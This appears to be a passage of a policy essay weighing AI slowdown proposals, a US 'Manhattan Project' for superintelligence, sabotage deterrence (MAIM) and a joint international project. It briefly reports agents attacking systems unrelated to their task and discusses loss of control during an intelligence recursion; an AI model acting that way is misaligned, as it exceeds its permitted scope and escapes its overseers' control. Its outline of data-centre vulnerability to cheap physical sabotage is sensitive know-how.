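In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. MIRI's draft treaty followed in November as an example of how such a ban might work. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the treaty, conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist, and estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

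In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that the industry might soon have to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would be at too great a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues had made much the same argument about states.

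Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. He was alarmed by the faster progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of development and then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He still thought that the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed that researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

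Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation in November but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it was possible to build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, it would stop building AI, a conditional halt by one company on its own judgement. His proposed law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. One would expect the shorter wait if competition limits how much a company can restrain itself.

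A wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within a six-month lead over China, but several in a row might use up that lead. Amodei wants to maintain export controls on chips, which would help preserve it. His slowdown would therefore depend less on Chinese cooperation than a moratorium would, at least at first.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

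The critics objected mainly to who would be in charge. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Mowshowitz thought that Amodei asked for too little, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he called even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

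The Chinese government's first response was hostile. On 14 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presented this as a reply to Amodei's demand for continued restrictions on chip sales, so the statement is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Around the time of a Chinese state visit later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not oblige either country to slow down, but it could help them discuss an accident before one of them resorted to sabotage.

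## The monopoly strategy: one project to reach superintelligence first

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly describe the American version of the monopoly strategy. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct private industry for national defence, to channel AI chips into a desert compound. Top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, would work there with the stated goal of building superintelligence and gaining a strategic monopoly.

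*Superintelligence Strategy* traces the idea to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, but the commission's proposal was less dramatic. Its *2024 Report to Congress* urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the supplies they need. DX is the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must fill DX orders before others.

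Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right about the Act, although a DX rating would give the project priority in buying chips, not authority to seize them. "Superintelligence" is also a fair reading, since the commission defines AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". But the recommendation doesn't mention a desert compound, Chinese staff or a strategic monopoly. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnership with industry and gave no specific investment strategy.

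The desert setting probably comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* popularised the idea of such a project. He ends the chapter *IV. The Project* with "See you in the desert, friends." Rivals would see a secret compound as a bid for dominance, but they might see contracts for existing data centres as ordinary business. Still, a government that announces a race has already revealed much about its intentions.

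### The advocates' case

Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, regardless of what anyone recommends, and he thinks it should. He argues that no startup can keep Chinese intelligence services from stealing its models, so leaving superintelligence to private companies would effectively give it to Beijing. He also thinks no chief executive should command something powerful enough to overthrow the government. Finally, he expects that competing companies would rush through a recursion, whereas a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety.

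He expects an arrangement similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and does not insist on nationalisation. The United States would build superintelligence with other democracies, then offer countries outside the group a share of the benefits and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own projects. This is gentler than the plan Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but China would have to trust a promise that the United States could break as soon as it was far enough ahead.

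Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examines how such a project might work. They toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable the $2 billion site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Cheap additions could block the simplest versions of the attack, but other weaknesses would take years to fix because many essential parts come from China.

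Harris and Harris conclude that the United States should start building secure sites immediately. They also want any national project to disrupt similar projects abroad, and to make attacks on its own sites traceable so that it can threaten retaliation. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centres. These advocates therefore expect sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but unlike them think the United States could withstand it.

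### Why the authors expect the project to fail

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily spot the compound and that rivals could attack it before it succeeded. Under the reasoning behind MAIM, China would have a motive to attack. Supporters of the project must therefore assume that China would accept either lasting inferiority or the risk of "omnicide", the death of everyone.

A flowchart in the paper shows possible outcomes of the strategy. In the caption's example, nobody sabotages the project, and the United States pulls ahead of China and keeps control of a recursion. The recursion produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, so the balance of power hardly changes, but China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. If the United States had lost control, the result could have been omnicide. According to the caption, omnicide is the worst foreseeable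 outcome and extreme escalation is the typical one.

The example shows how even a disappointing project could damage relations. Extreme escalation is not necessarily likely, though, since a flowchart can have many branches that end badly and one good branch that is more probable than all of them. Mowshowitz finds the chart too pessimistic. He thinks it assumes that China would take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone had built it, and he adds that even a successful strike need not lead to escalation.

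The obvious defence is to put the data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would have to cool an enormous supercomputer below ground, and would struggle to enlarge it if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still reach it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the United States valued.

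"Superintelligence Strategy" gives no source for these estimates. The delay looks like a more serious obstacle than the money. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months to build, a buried one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. A country with a lead of about six months would lose it long before the site opened. The United States could keep using ordinary data centres meanwhile, but those would remain exposed.

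### When a rival would attack

A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to show what the critics dispute. Suppose that a rival attacks if

s × p × L > C

Here p is the probability the rival assigns to the project bringing it disaster, L is the loss it would suffer from that disaster, s is the share of that loss that sabotage would avert, and C is the harm from the escalation that might follow. If L = 100, C = 20 and s = 0.5, the rival attacks only if p is above 0.4.

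The probabilities of the two ways of losing add up. A rival that saw a 25 percent chance of American domination and a 20 percent chance that the Americans would lose control would have a p of 0.45. It would attack, although neither danger alone would be enough to make it do so.

Several critics doubt that p would get so high. Mowshowitz notes that preventive strikes have been rare even when they made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Some of the historical examples in "Superintelligence Strategy" support him. Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither. The original Manhattan Project is another awkward precedent. Soviet spies learned about it while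 it was under way, and Moscow used what they stole to build its own bomb. (The two countries were then allies against Germany, which made sabotage less attractive.)

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also question whether one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal its models. In his later review, Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who do believe this might still misjudge a rival's progress, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers harder to observe than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests.

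Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. They expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to this as American ones, and say that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when much less is at stake. They answer the objection that bombing a data centre is unthinkable by noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

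China would probably learn of an American project through routine spying, but its leaders might not be convinced enough to risk war. The point about norms is fair, though norms may change too slowly. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and nobody attacked it to end its monopoly.

### Red lines and timing

A rival also has to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney share MIRI's worry about small steps, and contrast them with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise doubts that states could define reliable signs that a rival was close. She thinks threats to energy supplies, data centres or access to chips might still influence a rival.

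Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, because under most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

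But taking down a power grid is plainly hostile, and a government can choose not to do it. AI companies automate their research gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons, so they could cross a vague line without anyone intending to.

A further problem is that p and s probably move in opposite directions. Early in a project, the rival might put p at 0.2 and s at 0.8, since it doubts the danger but could still do a lot of damage. Near the end, it might put p at 0.8 and s at 0.2. In both cases s × p × L is 16, which is less than the cost of 20. The rival would attack only midway through, when p and s are both about 0.5 and the product is 25. If the project moved quickly, the rival might miss its chance.

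### How much sabotage would achieve

Mowshowitz suspects that sabotage would gain only a few months. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AIs take over more of the work and the checking, and cyberattacks to become harder once companies defend themselves seriously. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or spread training across many sites. If s were only 0.2 in the example, the rival would have no reason to attack even if it were certain of disaster.

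Hendrycks and Khoja respond that advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily. Most companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. The evidence on repairs supports them. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes transformers and other essential parts as slow to replace, and the site Harris and Harris visited could have been out of action for up to a year. A six-month delay could matter a great deal to a country six months behind, although that country might have to attack repeatedly to stay level.

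Attacks could also provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy that left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and suggest that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics treat MAIM like nuclear retaliation. A saboteur only has to stop the project, so its weapons need not survive a first strike and nobody needs to know who was responsible. Secrecy could lower C and so make sabotage attractive even if it achieved little. If C were 4 instead of 20, a rival whose attacks averted only a fifth of the loss would act once p exceeded 0.2.

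Even effective sabotage might not persuade a government to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and would learn from its rivals' growing pressure which methods alarmed them most. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it weakens the case against a monopoly, since a project that rivals only slow down might still succeed.

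Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as a whole. The first two alone give 42 percent, which is a better estimate of the chance that a Manhattan Project would suffer serious sabotage. That is a large risk for such an expensive project, but far below the near-certainty that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

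Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, such as an attack based on poor intelligence. Their point is fair, and it counts against a Manhattan Project whether or not MAIM works. Some RAND researchers would avoid both the race and MAIM's threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In the model, assurances would lower p. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that an all-out race would endanger the United States, and proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient. That would lower s, because attacks would achieve less.

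### What remains if rivals would not attack

If the critics are right that rivals would not attack, or that an attack would achieve little, then both MAIM and the paper's main argument against a monopoly fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could reject MAIM, protect and conceal its projects, and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. In the example, retaliation that raised C to 60 would prevent an attack at any level of belief, because p would have to exceed 1.2 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

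The danger of losing control would remain, because it does not depend on what rivals do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people began a full-speed recursion with today's best safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Successfully defending the project against sabotage would remove one of the few things that might interrupt the recursion.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that racing governments would accept at least a 10 percent risk of losing control. Even 10 percent is about 33,000 times the limit Compton set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. They place Compton's decision on a limit after Germany's defeat, when the original race was over. But in his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled discussing the danger with Robert Oppenheimer in 1942 and deciding that even Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending humanity. If his memory was accurate, people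 can remain cautious during a race. But the physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere and show that it was tiny, and nobody can yet do that for an intelligence recursion.

Aschenbrenner would reply that a merged project could at least pause when its tests gave worrying results. But with a six-month lead, it could not pause many times. Mowshowitz also fears that an American race would force China to try much harder than before.

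### An international project

The monopoly strategy also has an international form, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946 but do not discuss it further because it "has gained less policymaker interest". Low interest is a weak reason in a paper written to change policymakers' minds, and it does not show whether the idea is good.

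The argument in "Superintelligence Strategy" against a Manhattan Project does not easily apply to a joint project that includes China. If China helped to run the project and shared the results, it would have less reason to fear domination and could see for itself how the project handled safety. Attacking the project would also damage China's own investment. A consortium of democracies, like the one Aschenbrenner wants, would lack these advantages because it would exclude China.

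The Baruch Plan shows why such a project would be hard to start. The United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. A leading AI power would face a similar dispute over when to share its models and who could overrule it. Countries outside the consortium might still feel threatened, members might run secret projects, and whoever gained control of the joint project would have enormous power. These objections are serious, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not make them. If they did, they would have to explain why the same objections do not apply to the jointly supervised recursion they hope will eventually happen.

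### Projects already under way

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence. Some are comparable in scale to the original Manhattan Project. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, spending on the wartime project peaked at 0.4 percent of the American economy, or about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. One might ask why rivals have not attacked these projects if they will not tolerate them.

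One possible answer is that the risk of attack depends on the gap in AI capabilities between countries. A commenter defending the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that states have less reason to attack while the gap stays small, and that stealing a model is a way to close it. This fits the claim by Harris and Harris that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. A country that can copy its rival's work would lose by destroying it too early. But on this account the danger comes from a sudden lead, which a private company could gain as easily as a government compound.

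No American government programme has come close to the plan Hendrycks and colleagues describe. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research by giving AI access to the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, not to merge the AI companies or win a race to superintelligence. Defense.info reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy relies on private investment in computing power, and that Congress ordered the department to set up a committee to assess rivals' progress in AI.

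No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. This is only weak evidence that none has tried, because training runs often go wrong without sabotage and a careful saboteur could make an attack look like an ordinary failure.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the Middle East and hit commercial data centres run by Amazon Web Services (Kollars, *Data Center Warfare*, 2026). TRENDS's *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* places two of them in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and interprets the strikes as Iran's attempt to disable computing that supported its enemies' military operations. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable and that a state will attack them during a war. Starting a war by striking a site on American soil would be a much harder decision for China.
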